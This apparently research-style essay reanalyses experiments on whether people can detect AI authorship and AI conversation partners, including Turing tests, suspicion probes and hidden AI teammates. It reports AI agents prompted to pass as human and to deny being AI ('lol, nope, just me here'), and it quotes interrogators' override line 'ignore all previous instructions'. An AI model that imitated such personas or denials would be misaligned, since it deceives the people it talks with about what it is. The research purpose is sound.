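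Using the same text for every group does keep the effect of suspicion separate from the effect of AI wording, which can change an impression by itself. PsyPost describes live chat experiments in which Jung and colleagues controlled whether each partner could send AI-suggested replies, and reports that actual and suspected AI use had different effects. If AI wording makes a sender more likeable and suspicion makes them less likeable, the two effects could cancel out in the average impression. That can't have happened with Alex's emails, because every group read the same words.

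To estimate how much suspicion the ratings could miss, Zhu and Molnar assume that an unsure reader's rating falls between the "human" and "chatbot" scores, in proportion to how likely AI seems. Those scores were 1.33 apart. The group that knew it could be either scored 0.26 below the human group, which on this assumption implies that they put the probability of AI at 19% on average. For the group that knew nothing, the 95% interval allows for a score up to 0.08 below the human group's, which corresponds to an average suspicion of at most 6%.

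But people may not mark a sender down in proportion to their doubts. Suppose the readers who knew Alex might have used AI thought the chances were even and gave Alex the benefit of the doubt. The same gap of 0.08 would then allow an average suspicion of about 15% among readers who knew nothing. And if people reserve judgment until they are nearly certain, someone could think AI fairly likely and still give Alex full marks. Zhu and Molnar mention this possibility. Readers may feel that wrongly blaming an honest writer is worse than being naive, and that caution would affect even a private rating.

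The drop from 0.43 to 0.13 suggests that AI hadn't come to mind for at least some readers before the reminder. Caution alone doesn't explain it, because a reminder should have made little difference to readers who were already weighing the possibility of AI. The reminder may also have led readers to think the researchers expected people to hold AI against Alex, which could explain part of the effect.

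The participants knew that AI messages existed, but they didn't apply this knowledge to the email in front of them. On average, they estimated that 32% of Americans, and 25% of the people they were close to, used AI at least once a week to write or edit messages.

Zhu and Molnar also call the readers who got the reminder too trusting, because 46% of the sample had used AI for a message in the previous two weeks. But to judge a message, a reader needs the share of messages written with AI, not the share of people who use it. Participants had used AI for messages on an average of 2.25 days out of 14, or 16% of days, and presumably wrote other messages unaided on those days. A long, polished email is more likely than most messages to come from AI, but the reminded readers' 19% isn't obviously naive. The near-zero suspicion in the group without a reminder is harder to defend.

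Before the ratings, participants wrote down their first impression of Alex in their own words. These answers could show directly how many people thought of AI unprompted, as in Groh and colleagues' experiment, which asked viewers of political speeches only what came to mind. Zhu and Molnar instead counted positive and negative words. By that measure, even readers who had just got the reminder didn't differ reliably from those who believed Alex wrote the email, so it is too crude to detect even suspicion that the researchers had planted.

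Imaginary emails are also limited evidence, because the scenario introduces Alex as the sender and a cooperative participant accepts that. People might read a real cover letter more warily when they have to decide whether to hire its author, and Molnar plans to test whether high stakes have that effect.

### Belief as the default

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain why people are poor at spotting lies, would predict most of these results. It holds that people automatically believe what others tell them, without considering that it might be false, unless something such as a contradiction triggers doubt. A fluent thank-you letter contains no such trigger, so readers would not start to doubt it until a researcher remarked that a chatbot may have written it. That would explain why the reminder lowered the ratings.

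Critics such as the psychologist Chris Street argue that people have no such default and instead use whatever evidence they have. When a message offers few clues, these critics say, people rely on what they know about the setting, including that most people tell the truth most of the time. Trust is then a sensible guess, and it should weaken in people who think deception is common.

The heavy AI users provide a partial test of the critics' account. They believed that more of the people around them used AI for messages, so if the critics are right, they should have been more suspicious of Alex. They weren't, which fits the default better. But the link between people's own use and their estimates of others' use was modest in some cases (the lowest correlation was 0.20), so the resulting difference in suspicion could be too small to detect.

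Applying the theory to AI also stretches it somewhat, because it concerns honesty, and people who send an AI-written email under their own name aren't necessarily lying. Many of them may not think they have deceived the recipient.

### Accusations when half the statements are lies

Default trust should matter less when people know that deception is common. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) created such a situation in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. Their experiment is about lies, not AI authorship, but it shows what people do when they must either accuse a stranger or let the matter go.

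The researchers collected true and false statements about people's weekend plans. Each of 2,040 judges then read one statement and decided whether it was a lie. The judges knew that half the statements were lies. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and they knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus, whether or not it was justified.

Without help, judges called only 19% of statements lies. In another group, every judge saw the prediction of an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. In a third, judges could buy the prediction for £0.05. The published percentages are enough to calculate hit and false alarm rates, where a hit is a lie that the judge called a lie.

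| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 16% | 23% | −0.26 | 0.88 |
| All judges saw the prediction | 37% | 24% | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Judges could buy the prediction | 33% | 31% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Algorithm alone | 81% | 47% | 0.94 | −0.40 |

Judges without the algorithm had no useful ability to detect lies and were reluctant to accuse anyone. Von Schenk and colleagues see this as support for truth-default theory and as a sign that people shy away from accusing others. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded what the judges privately believed.

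The payoffs make reluctance reasonable. A judge who can't tell lies from truth wins the £0.50 half the time with either answer, so answering "true" costs nothing and spares the author. The formula for the best threshold leads to the same choice. Perhaps the harder question is why a fifth of the judges accused someone anyway. To separate belief from reluctance, one could run the same task with no consequences for the author. If the accusation rate then rose to about half, reluctance was the reason for the low rate. If it stayed near 19%, the judges probably believed what they read.

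When every judge saw the algorithm's prediction, accusations rose from 19% to 30%. These judges made 54 more correct accusations than the group without the algorithm, and only 3 more false ones, so the algorithm gave people information they lacked rather than just making them readier to accuse. Yet when it flagged a statement as a lie, only 40% of judges made the accusation, whereas 87% accepted its prediction that a statement was true.

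That 40% seems to be an average over two kinds of judge. When judges had to pay for the prediction, about 31% bought it, and 85% of those buyers accused the author when the algorithm flagged a lie. Judges who didn't buy it accused about 20% of the time. If the judges who saw the prediction for free were the same mixture, with 31% following the algorithm and the rest ignoring it, 40% would accuse after a flag, which matches the observed rate.

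Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the algorithm let people who bought its predictions shift responsibility for an accusation onto it, but the evidence for this is weak. Judges who believed the algorithm was better than they were were more likely to want its prediction, but how guilty they said they would feel about a false accusation didn't predict whether they wanted it. The buyers also weren't clearly more eager to accuse to begin with. When the researchers withheld the prediction from people who had asked for it, 28% accused the author, compared with 21% of those who hadn't asked, and the difference could be due to chance.

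*Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports a study in which people distrusted an AI lie detector more the higher its confidence that someone had lied, which made the combined human and AI judgments less accurate. A reader with strong evidence that a text is AI-written might hesitate in the same way, though nobody has shown this.

### Participants who know and don't tell

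The judges had to give an answer, but many experiments with hidden AI either wait for participants to mention a suspicion or ask about it once at the end. Psychologists also use such questions, called suspicion probes, in other experiments that involve deception, and have known for decades that the answers are unreliable.

Orne's *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) explained why participants and experimenters may both prefer not to know that a deception has failed. Participants want to be useful to science, and most realize that their data are worthless if they have seen through the deception. The experimenter doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called this a "pact of ignorance". In his example, a researcher plants actors in a group and afterwards asks the one real participant, "You didn't realize that the other fellows were confederates, did you?" The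 participant says no, and neither of them pursues it.

He also illustrated how far people will go along with an experiment. When a researcher asked acquaintances for a favor and then told them to do five push-ups, they asked why. When the researcher asked others to take part in an experiment and made the same request, they typically asked "Where?"

*Probing Suspicion Among Participants in Deception Research* (Taylor and Shepperd, 1996) reports a clear case, found by accident, of participants who detected a deception but did not tell the experimenter. Seven students were taking part in a pilot study that gave them false feedback on their performance. A graduate student who knew about the deception had secretly taken the place of an eighth, who had canceled. When the experimenter left the room, the seven compared their feedback, against instructions, and worked out that it was false. After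 the session, the experimenter announced that the study had involved deception and asked three times whether anyone had been suspicious, but none of the seven said they had. Six had also filled in questionnaires as if they still believed the feedback.

These students had a special reason to stay silent, because speaking up would have meant admitting they had broken a rule. They were also sitting together, so each could see the others keeping quiet. We can't estimate from seven people in one room how often participants in general voice their suspicions.

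Other researchers have deliberately tipped people off. An actor posing as a fellow student tells the participant what the experiment is about, and the researcher later asks whether the participant knew anything beforehand. Because the researcher knows who got the tip, the share who admit it directly measures the voicing rate. Nichols and Maner did this with 100 participants in *The good-subject effect* (2008), and none admitted it. Participants also tended to behave in ways that confirmed the hypothesis they had heard. Sagarin, Rhoads and Cialdini got an admission from 1 of 81 people in 1998, and Levy from 1 of 16 in 1967. Participants in Newberry's 1973 experiments admitted it more often, but between 30 and 80% still lied about the tip.

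These figures are probably too pessimistic for someone who suspects AI, because admitting to a tip gets another student into trouble, while voicing one's own suspicion doesn't. In a later experiment with 139 psychology students, an actor told 69 of them that the personality profile they were about to receive was fake. When questioned afterwards, 36 of the 69, or about half, clearly showed that they knew about the deception, but very few said that anyone had told them, so most protected their source. Even if half of the people who suspect AI say so, an experiment in which 10% of participants report a suspicion would have had 20% who held one, provided that nobody claimed a suspicion they didn't have.

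It is also uncertain how well findings from psychology students carry over to online volunteers. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports three experiments in which researchers revealed the hypothesis to randomly chosen participants on Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay. Participants' beliefs about the hypothesis changed, but their behavior in a money-sharing game, a moral dilemma and a test of attitudes towards a group did not. Zhu and Molnar and von Schenk and colleagues recruited on the same site, so eagerness to please may have affected their results less than Orne would have feared. But the three experiments tested whether people act on what they know about a study, not whether they would admit to knowing it.

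### Questions that get more admissions

People are more likely to disclose a suspicion if someone asks. Researchers had 456 students read descriptions of situations like these and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to tell the experimenter. The average rating was 2.62 if nobody asked and 3.49 if they were asked in a computer questionnaire. Ratings for the other ways of asking, including a direct question from the experimenter, were close to those for the questionnaire. These are predictions about imaginary situations, and the students gave lower ratings for "the average participant" than for themselves. Their reasons for keeping quiet were mostly practical. They worried about ruining the study (44%), losing their credit or payment (39%) or getting someone else into trouble (35%), and 26% were afraid of looking foolish.

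What participants admit also depends on how they are asked. Orne advised starting with an open question, such as what the participant thinks the experiment is about, and leaving specific questions until much later. He would not accept "I don't know" and encouraged people to guess. He found that the overwhelming majority of students, when pressed this way, had definite ideas about the hypothesis. In 1970, Golding and Lichtenstein got more admissions by telling participants that honest answers mattered to the scientific integrity of the study.

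The evidence is mixed on whether people disclose more in a questionnaire than in an interview. Newberry found that people admitted to having been tipped off more often on a questionnaire than in person to the experimenter. In a later experiment with 624 students, those who took a computer survey reported slightly more suspicion than those who were interviewed (a difference of 0.28 standard deviations), but they were no more likely to admit that someone had tipped them off.

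Offering half of those 624 students a $5 gift certificate for correctly stating the study's purpose raised reported suspicion by a similarly small amount. In the experiment with 139 students, a reward of extra course credit also increased the number who showed that they knew about the deception. But it made them less likely to say that someone had told them, perhaps because they feared that this would disqualify their answer.

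That smaller experiment got much more disclosure overall than the larger one. The researchers had strengthened the appeal to scientific integrity, reworded the question about tips, added more questions, and made everyone spend at least five minutes answering alone at a computer. They made all these changes at once and also used a different cover story, so the results don't show which change helped.

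The best time to ask depends on whether the question is about a fact or a suspicion. After the experimenters revealed the deception to the 624 students, those who had received a tip admitted it more often than before, while those who hadn't still almost never claimed to have received one. But both groups also reported more suspicion after the reveal, and some of them were probably saving face. In an AI study, it is therefore better to ask "Did you suspect that your partner was an AI?" before the reveal.

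In the Association for Psychological Science's *Does Psychology Need More Effective Suspicion Probes?*, the psychologist David Chester warns that asking participants about suspicion before the reveal can make them look back on the whole study with suspicion. He wants researchers to stop excluding participants based on these probes until someone has validated them, which nobody has done systematically. Past studies are also hard to learn from. Of 1,130 studies published in a leading social psychology journal between 2000 and 2022, 75% reported some form of deception, but only 12% reported a suspicion probe.

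Orne also saw that participants may work out an experiment's purpose only afterwards, from how they behaved in it. He therefore described the whole procedure to people who hadn't taken part, showed them the materials, and asked them the same questions as the real participants, so their guesses couldn't come from their own behavior. He acknowledged that the questions can still hint at an answer, and recommended an interviewer who doesn't know how the participant behaved. A researcher who hides AI agents among human partners can measure how much suspicion the questions produce by asking the same questions of people whose partners were all human. The share of these people who say they suspected AI is the false alarm rate, and without it a high rate of reported suspicion is as hard to interpret as a low one.

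## Live conversation tests

A Turing test requires a verdict after every conversation, so interrogators can't keep their suspicions to themselves. The interrogator's hidden partner, called the witness, tries to seem human. In the two-party version, each interrogator talks to one witness and then answers "human" or "AI". In the three-party version, which is closer to what Turing described, the interrogator talks to a human and a machine side by side and decides which is the human. Researchers have concluded from both versions that people can't tell the difference, but a score of 50% means something different in each.

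### One partner at a time

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), 402 interrogators each had one conversation of up to five minutes. About 100 talked to another participant, 100 to GPT-4, 100 to the older GPT-3.5, and 100 to ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The prompt for the two GPT models described a young, sassy person who makes typos, is bad at math and isn't trying very hard to win. The software also delayed the machines' replies to imitate the time a person takes to read and type.

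| Witness | Judged human | Judged AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 67% | 33% | |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 46% | 0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50% | 50% | 0.44 |
| ELIZA | 22% | 78% | 1.21 |

The paper's title rests on comparing GPT-4's 54% with 50%, the score Jones and Bergen expected if interrogators were no better than chance. But people who are guessing don't have to answer "human" half the time. Interrogators who can't tell GPT-4 from a person will call it human as often as they call real people human, which here was 67%, 13 points above GPT-4's score. If sharper interrogators called 98% of real people human and GPT-4 human half the time, GPT-4 would still "pass" by the 50% benchmark, even though they could clearly tell it from a person (d′ = 2.05).

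Using the human rate as the benchmark gives a hit rate of 46% and a false alarm rate of 33%, so d′ is 0.34 and c is 0.27. Interrogators with that d′ would pick the machine out of a pair just under 60% of the time.

Jones and Bergen also tested this comparison as a separate hypothesis and reported that humans passed significantly more often than GPT-4 (z = 2.42, p = 0.017). Recalculating from the rounded percentages gives a weaker result, with z about 1.9 and a 95% interval for d′ of roughly −0.01 to 0.69. For GPT-3.5, which did about as well as GPT-4, the interval is 0.09 to 0.79. Together, these results are fair evidence that interrogators had some ability to detect these models.

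Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to guard against a false null result. They counted GPT-4 as passing only if the same experiment could show that ELIZA failed, and it did show this. However, ELIZA's d′ of 1.21 is more than three times GPT-4's 0.34, so an experiment that can detect the larger difference with 100 conversations may easily miss the smaller one.

The base rate also complicates the results. Three quarters of the witnesses were machines, but the instructions said only that the partner would be a human or an AI, chosen at random. Interrogators answered "AI" in 52% of games, about what one would expect if they assumed even odds. They were right 60% of the time, whereas someone who answered "AI" in every game would have been right 75% of the time.

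This makes it hard to say which questions worked. Interrogators were right in 75% of games where they asked about human experiences, 78% where they asked logic or math questions, and 80% where they accused the witness of being an AI. Jones and Bergen warn that the accusations may have come from people who had already made up their minds. But an interrogator with no ability to detect AI could also reach 75% by always answering "AI", so questions that only made people readier to say "AI" would have looked effective. Hit and false alarm rates for each kind of question would show whether it improved sensitivity or just lowered the threshold for saying "AI".

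Interrogators mistook a third of the real people for machines. One was 100% confident that a human was an AI because the replies were slow and the person wouldn't say where they grew up. Jones and Bergen suggest that as people come to expect more of AI, they will mistake more humans for it. In signal detection terms, their threshold for answering "AI" would fall.

The conclusion fits a newer model, GPT-4o, better. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, added a replication with undergraduates and GPT-4o. The students judged GPT-4o to be human in 77% of games and real people to be human in 71%. That gives a d′ of −0.19, so there was no sign that they could detect it. The new abstract is also worded more cautiously than the old one, with a system passing "on some interpretations".

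Even for one model, there is no single answer to how well people can detect it. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges*, gave transcripts of the undergraduates' conversations to 50 other students, who read 50 each. They judged 73% of the human witnesses to be human. GPT-4o's results depended on its prompt:

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Judged human | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the interrogator that you are human | 30% | 1.14 |
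| Be sarcastic and moody | 64% | 0.25 |
| Write informally, with spelling and grammar errors | 84% | −0.38 |

The readers did nearly as well as the interrogators, the students who had held the conversations. Across all witnesses, d′ was 0.69 for readers and 0.81 for interrogators, and the difference in accuracy could be due to chance. Interrogators could choose their own questions and see how long the replies took, but apparently neither advantage helped them much.

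### Two partners side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) tested 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers from Prolific, who took turns as interrogator and human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with the witness and a machine on a split screen, and had up to five minutes to identify the human. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages each.

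Jones and Bergen give three reasons for preferring this format. First, the interrogator can compare the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of one. Second, the format fixes the base rate. Someone who meets one witness at a time may decide that nearly all of them are human, or nearly all machines, but these interrogators knew they had one of each, as UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* confirms. Third, Jones and Bergen argue that a machine chosen as the human half the time here is indistinguishable from a person, whereas a high score in a two-party test shows only that people easily mistake it for a person.

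Participants are right about the base rate. The format is a forced choice, so reluctance to say "AI" can't affect the score, and 50% is the correct benchmark. *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination* notes that c, the measure of response bias, has no reasonable interpretation in forced-choice tasks.

The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Interrogators were right in the remaining games, and d′ comes from the forced-choice formula.

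| AI witness | Online workers | Students | All games | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% | −0.86 |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% | −0.22 |
| LLaMa-3.1, no persona | 47% | 26% | 38% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 42% | 28% | 35% | 0.53 |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 25% | 17% | 22% | 1.11 |

The persona was a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Models without it were still told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and they also had the game's instructions and recent news. In each population, however, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do statistically significantly better than ELIZA.

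An average near 50% doesn't show that people can't tell a machine from a person, even in this format. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 56% of its games, but that figure combines online workers, who mostly picked the machine as the human (d′ = −0.54), with students, who did slightly better than chance (d′ = 0.16). The gap between the two groups is too large to put down to luck. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on knowledge they shared with their fellow students, such as slang and campus lunch spots.

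Jones and Bergen may also have made the task harder by asking people to find the human. In the experiment described earlier, Zhao and colleagues found that people did much better against GPT-5 when asked to find the AI instead. Frequent chatbot users in the same experiment were better at finding the AI but no better at finding the human, which could be why chatbot use made no consistent difference in the three-party test.

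### What it means to lose 73% of the time

GPT-4.5 with the persona clearly succeeded at deceiving interrogators, who chose it over a real person as the human in 185 of 254 games. They were therefore right in 27% of games, which gives a d′ of −0.86, with a 95% interval of about −1.09 to −0.63.

But a d′ of −0.86 is so far below chance that people must have noticed a real difference and misread it, as they did with the satirical art critique. "Cannot distinguish" would be accurate only if d′ were near 0.

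Reversing one's judgment helps only if one knows what sort of character the machine is playing. Someone who always chose the *less* human-seeming witness as the human would have been right in 73% of the games against GPT-4.5 with the persona, but wrong in 78% of those against GPT-4o and 77% of those against ELIZA.

The reasons interrogators gave suggest what misled them. They mentioned the witness's language most often, for example that "they had a typo". Some chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that interrogators compare witnesses with their own ideas of how humans and AI behave. A machine can then beat real people by fitting the interrogator's idea of a human better than they do, or by going against the interrogator's idea of an AI.

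Jones and Bergen also consider the objection that a machine chosen as the human *more* often than real people has failed a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people differ too, and a particularly convincing human witness might also beat most rivals. This is a fair point, because one persona played all 254 games against a varied set of humans. The d′ of −0.86 measures how far that persona was from the average human witness, so some people may still talk like it. The human witnesses had no persona to play, and Jones and Bergen wonder whether they would have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also pretended to be introverted 19-year-olds who use slang.

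### More time and more evidence

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 online workers and conversations of exactly 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 with the persona won 59% of its games (89 of 150, d′ = −0.33), LLaMa-3.1 won 56% (84 of 151, d′ = −0.20), and ELIZA won 17%.

Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that time pressure didn't produce the original results, and the machines still won most of their games. But the extra time may have helped interrogators somewhat. LLaMa-3.1 had the same persona in both tests, and its win rate among online workers fell from 65% to 56%. ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is reliable by itself, but both are consistent with longer conversations helping. Interrogators in the five-minute games were also more accurate against LLaMa-3.1 when the conversation lasted longer.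 GPT-5's lower score can't be attributed to the extra time alone, because both the model and the time limit had changed.

Interrogators had no financial reason to try hard and no feedback on whether they were right to help them improve. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes a two-window test in which the human witness tries to help the interrogator identify the AI, and both earn a bonus if the interrogator succeeds. Jones and Bergen mention earlier three-party tests in which interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time.

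Speech gives listeners more cues than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test for systems that hold spoken conversations, people classified 73% of dialogues correctly. Nine AI models given the same task averaged 45%. Several models labeled most dialogues human and one strongly favored the machine label, so the low average partly reflects their decision thresholds.

### Questions that polite people don't ask

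In the five-minute games, interrogators mostly talked as they might with any stranger, making small talk in 61% of games and asking about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in half. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

Some of the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense words or hit keys at random. Others tried to override the machine's instructions with lines such as "ignore all previous instructions". Both tactics were rare. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of things like being in love or feeling the wind.

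Every game had one human and one machine, so a general readiness to say "AI" can't explain these differences, although it could in the two-party test. Jones and Bergen point out that skilled interrogators may have happened to like odd tactics and would have done well anyway. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen interrogators to use those tactics.

If the tactics do work, ordinary manners still make them hard to use. Nobody minds a string of nonsense in a Turing test, but typing one to a new colleague would seem strange at best, and telling them to ignore all previous instructions amounts to accusing them of being an AI. People with only a faint suspicion would have to risk giving offense to check it.

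Politeness may lower d′ as well as raise the threshold for speaking, because it can stop people from gathering evidence that would help them tell an AI from a person. Judges in a sorting task all see the same text, but what a judge learns in a conversation depends partly on what they are willing to ask. A low d′ from a polite chat may therefore underestimate how well the same people could detect AI if they felt free to probe.

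### AI teammates that nobody had mentioned

The experiment by Yan and colleagues is closer to everyday conversation. Groups of three spent ten minutes in a text chat ranking survival gear for an imagined plane crash, debating whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot. Participants expected to work with other participants, and nobody told them that a teammate might be an AI. The AI agents wrote short, casual messages with occasional mistakes. They had instructions to deflect questions about whether they were AI with a reply like "lol, nope, just me here".

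Participants waited until after the chat to say whether each teammate was human or AI, or that they weren't sure. They had to answer from memory, about a possibility they may not have considered while working on the task. Their 1,572 judgments gave the d′ of 0.117 reported earlier. Even at the top of its interval, 0.257, they would pick the AI out of a human-AI pair only 57% of the time.

Yan and colleagues describe participants as only slightly inclined to answer "human", because β was 1.065. *Detection and Discrimination of Auditory Alerts in Single- and Dual-Task Conditions* gives the usual reading of this measure, in which 1 is neutral and higher values mean reluctance to say "yes". As explained earlier, that reading fails when d′ is near 0. The formula for normal, equally wide curves shows by how much:

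β = e<sup>c × d′</sup>

Here c is 0.54, which indicates a marked reluctance to call teammates AI, but β is only 1.065 because d′ is just 0.117. With the same c, β would be 1.72 if d′ were 1 and 2.94 if d′ were 2. At a d′ of 0.117, even someone who called only 2 or 3% of their teammates AI would have a β of just 1.26.

Participants' reluctance to call teammates AI may have been justified. About 44% of the teammates they judged were AI. If both kinds of error were equally bad, the best criterion for a d′ of 0.117 would be about 2.2, higher than the one they used, so they called teammates AI more often than an ideal judge would have.

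How reluctant participants appear also depends on how "not sure" answers are counted. Yan and colleagues write that they excluded these answers, but their published rates include them as failures to say "AI". The table also gives the rates without them.

| Treatment of "not sure" | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as not saying "AI" | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
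| Left out | 38% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Counts as "AI" | 48% | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

If "not sure" was a polite way of voicing suspicion, the last row applies, and people were much more likely to suspect that a teammate was AI than to say so outright. But "not sure" may equally have meant that they had no idea. Participants gave this answer for 16% of AI teammates and 17% of human ones, so it did not distinguish between the two.

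### A gap in the ratings

AI teammates' slightly lower humanness ratings might simply reflect dislike. Half of the agents were instructed to be contrarian, and participants found those agents less supportive and less trustworthy.

The supportive agents make that explanation less likely. Participants rated them as more supportive than their human teammates (5.77 against 5.50 out of 7) and at least as trustworthy (5.57 against 5.47), yet still as less human (5.16 against 5.40). The overall gap in humanness ratings is small. It would let a judge pick the AI from a pair about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The published significance tests also treat all the ratings as independent, although many came from the same people and groups. Still, the gap is a reason not to read the d′ interval, which just includes zero, as proof that people have no ability to detect AI.

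### Whether anyone was good at it

Yan and colleagues also calculated d′ for each participant. It averaged −0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.697. They concluded that participants were uniformly poor at the task and that the average did not mask a skilled minority. But each person made only two judgments, which is far too few to support that conclusion.

Only people in groups of two humans and one AI judged one human teammate and one AI teammate. The width of the published interval suggests there were about 350 of them, although the table lists 786. With the correction that Yan and colleagues use for rates of 0 and 1, each of these people can score only 1.35 for getting both teammates right, −1.35 for getting both wrong, or 0 for giving both the same answer. Someone who guesses both correctly therefore gets the same score as someone who can reliably tell humans from AI.

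If 4% of participants could identify every teammate correctly and the rest answered "AI" at random 29% of the time, the overall hit rate would be 32% and the false alarm rate 28%, as in the actual data. Among 350 people in mixed groups, 14 would be perfect detectors, but about 70 others would get the same score by luck, so the scores couldn't show who had the skill. This noise could also hide a link between detection skill and AI literacy, which Yan and colleagues looked for and didn't find.

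Researchers need many judgments from each person to find skilled individuals. The students who read 50 transcripts each in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues come closer to meeting this need. Fifty judgments are enough to estimate one reader's d′ with a standard error of about 0.4, so a very good reader would stand out.

However, there is no evidence that the AI teammates faced such people. In the mixed groups, where participants could compare an AI and a human who had worked on the same task with them, d′ was 0.017 for contrarian agents and −0.068 for supportive ones. The intervals reach up to 0.31 and 0.21, so a weak ability remains possible, and ruling it out would take an equivalence test against a limit chosen in advance. But participants clearly missed most of the available cues. A statistical model using the same chats separated AI from human teammates with an AUC of 0.983, equivalent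 to a d′ of about 3. It did just as well without timing information, using features such as the AI agents' more varied vocabulary and lower share of function words like "the" and "of". Unlike the participants, the model had learned from labeled examples.

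## Tests in which people sort texts as human or AI

In a sorting task, people know that some items come from AI and have to label each one. A wrong label insults nobody, so there is little social reason to avoid answering "AI". In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), people who sorted 18 videos had a d′ of 0.66 and an average criterion of 0.02, which means they had almost no bias toward either label. By contrast, people who judged their teammates in the experiment by Yan and colleagues had a criterion of 0.54.

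Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI text, images or voices from human ones. The studies provided 34 estimates of the share of correct answers, with four studies providing two each. Their designs, materials and participants differed too much to pool the results, so Ramos used the share correct and the number of raters to calculate a 95% interval for each estimate. Eight intervals were above 50%, one was below it, and the other 25 included it. Ramos concludes that people in general don't reliably do better than chance.

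### What an interval around 50% can show

Ramos's intervals are much too wide because Ramos used the number of raters as the sample size, as if each rater had judged only one item. In one study, two raters identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos's method gives them an interval of about 33% to 100%, so their result counts among those whose intervals include chance.

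Suppose 20 raters sort 50 texts each and get 60% right on average. The review's method gives an interval of 39 to 78%. If the raters' individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an interval based on those scores is about 55 to 65%, which is clearly above chance. Average accuracy was 58% for the personal statements and academic texts in the review. At that accuracy, the review's method needs at least 151 raters to exclude chance (50%), and only eight of the 30 studies had that many.

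Even a correctly calculated confidence interval for accuracy supports the claim that people can't detect AI text only if the whole interval lies close to 50%. An interval of 45 to 65% is consistent with guessing, but also with a useful ability to tell AI text from human text.

Some of the accuracy figures also lack a false alarm rate. In one study, language instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation, which the review treats as accuracy far below chance. As described, the 28% is a hit rate, and if the instructors called only 5% of the human translations machine-made, their d′ would be 1.06. A missing false alarm rate can also make people seem better at detection than they are. One of the eight estimates above chance appears to be based on the 63.7% of AI images that people recognized, but people who couldn't tell the images apart would get the same figure if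 they called 63.7% of all images AI.

When a study reports recognition rates for both AI and human texts, those rates can suggest a quite different conclusion from the verdict on whether people can spot AI. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI excerpts written to resemble German theses and 64% of the human excerpts. These rates give a d′ of 0.53, higher than the 0.34 that interrogators achieved against GPT-4 in the two-party Turing test. Yet Ramos lists the study among 17 that cast doubt on whether people do better than chance.

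A paper's description of its d′ can also mislead. In *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) showed news and social media posts to 785 people and found an average d′ of 1.64, which they call "slightly better than random guessing". With a neutral threshold, that d′ means 79% correct, and even the lowest d′, 0.87 for social media posts without pictures, means 67%. Participants leaned towards answering "human", so people can remain reluctant to answer "AI" even when an accusation has no social consequences.

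### Picking one of two answers

Zhao and colleagues used a forced choice, which avoids the problem of missing false alarms. They kept only the short-story answers that earned full marks, so judges couldn't find the AI by looking for mistakes about the story. They made 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5.

The 3,824 human judges each made a single choice, so nobody could learn from earlier pairs or grow tired. Four people judged each pair under every combination of answer order and instruction (find the AI answer or find the human one). GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged pairs, and the table includes GPT-5's results.

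| Judge | AI answers from | Asked to find | Published d′ | d′ for a single text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | AI | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| People | GPT-4 | human | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| People | GPT-5 | AI | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| People | GPT-5 | human | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | AI | 2.09 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | human | 2.01 | 1.42 |

The last column divides the published figures by √2 to convert them from values for a pair of texts to values for one text. Zhao and colleagues counted "first" as a hit when the target came first and as a false alarm when it came second, then subtracted z(false alarm rate) from z(hit rate). Swapping the order moves the average difference between the two impressions from d′ to −d′, a distance of 2d′. The difference between impressions has a standard deviation of √2, so the published value is 2d′/√2, or √2 times the d′ for one text.

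After the conversion, people looking for GPT-5's answers did about as well as the lecturers did with their thesis excerpts. All four human results are reliably above zero, so people could tell GPT-5's answers from human ones. However, when they had to find the human answer, they were right only about 56% of the time.

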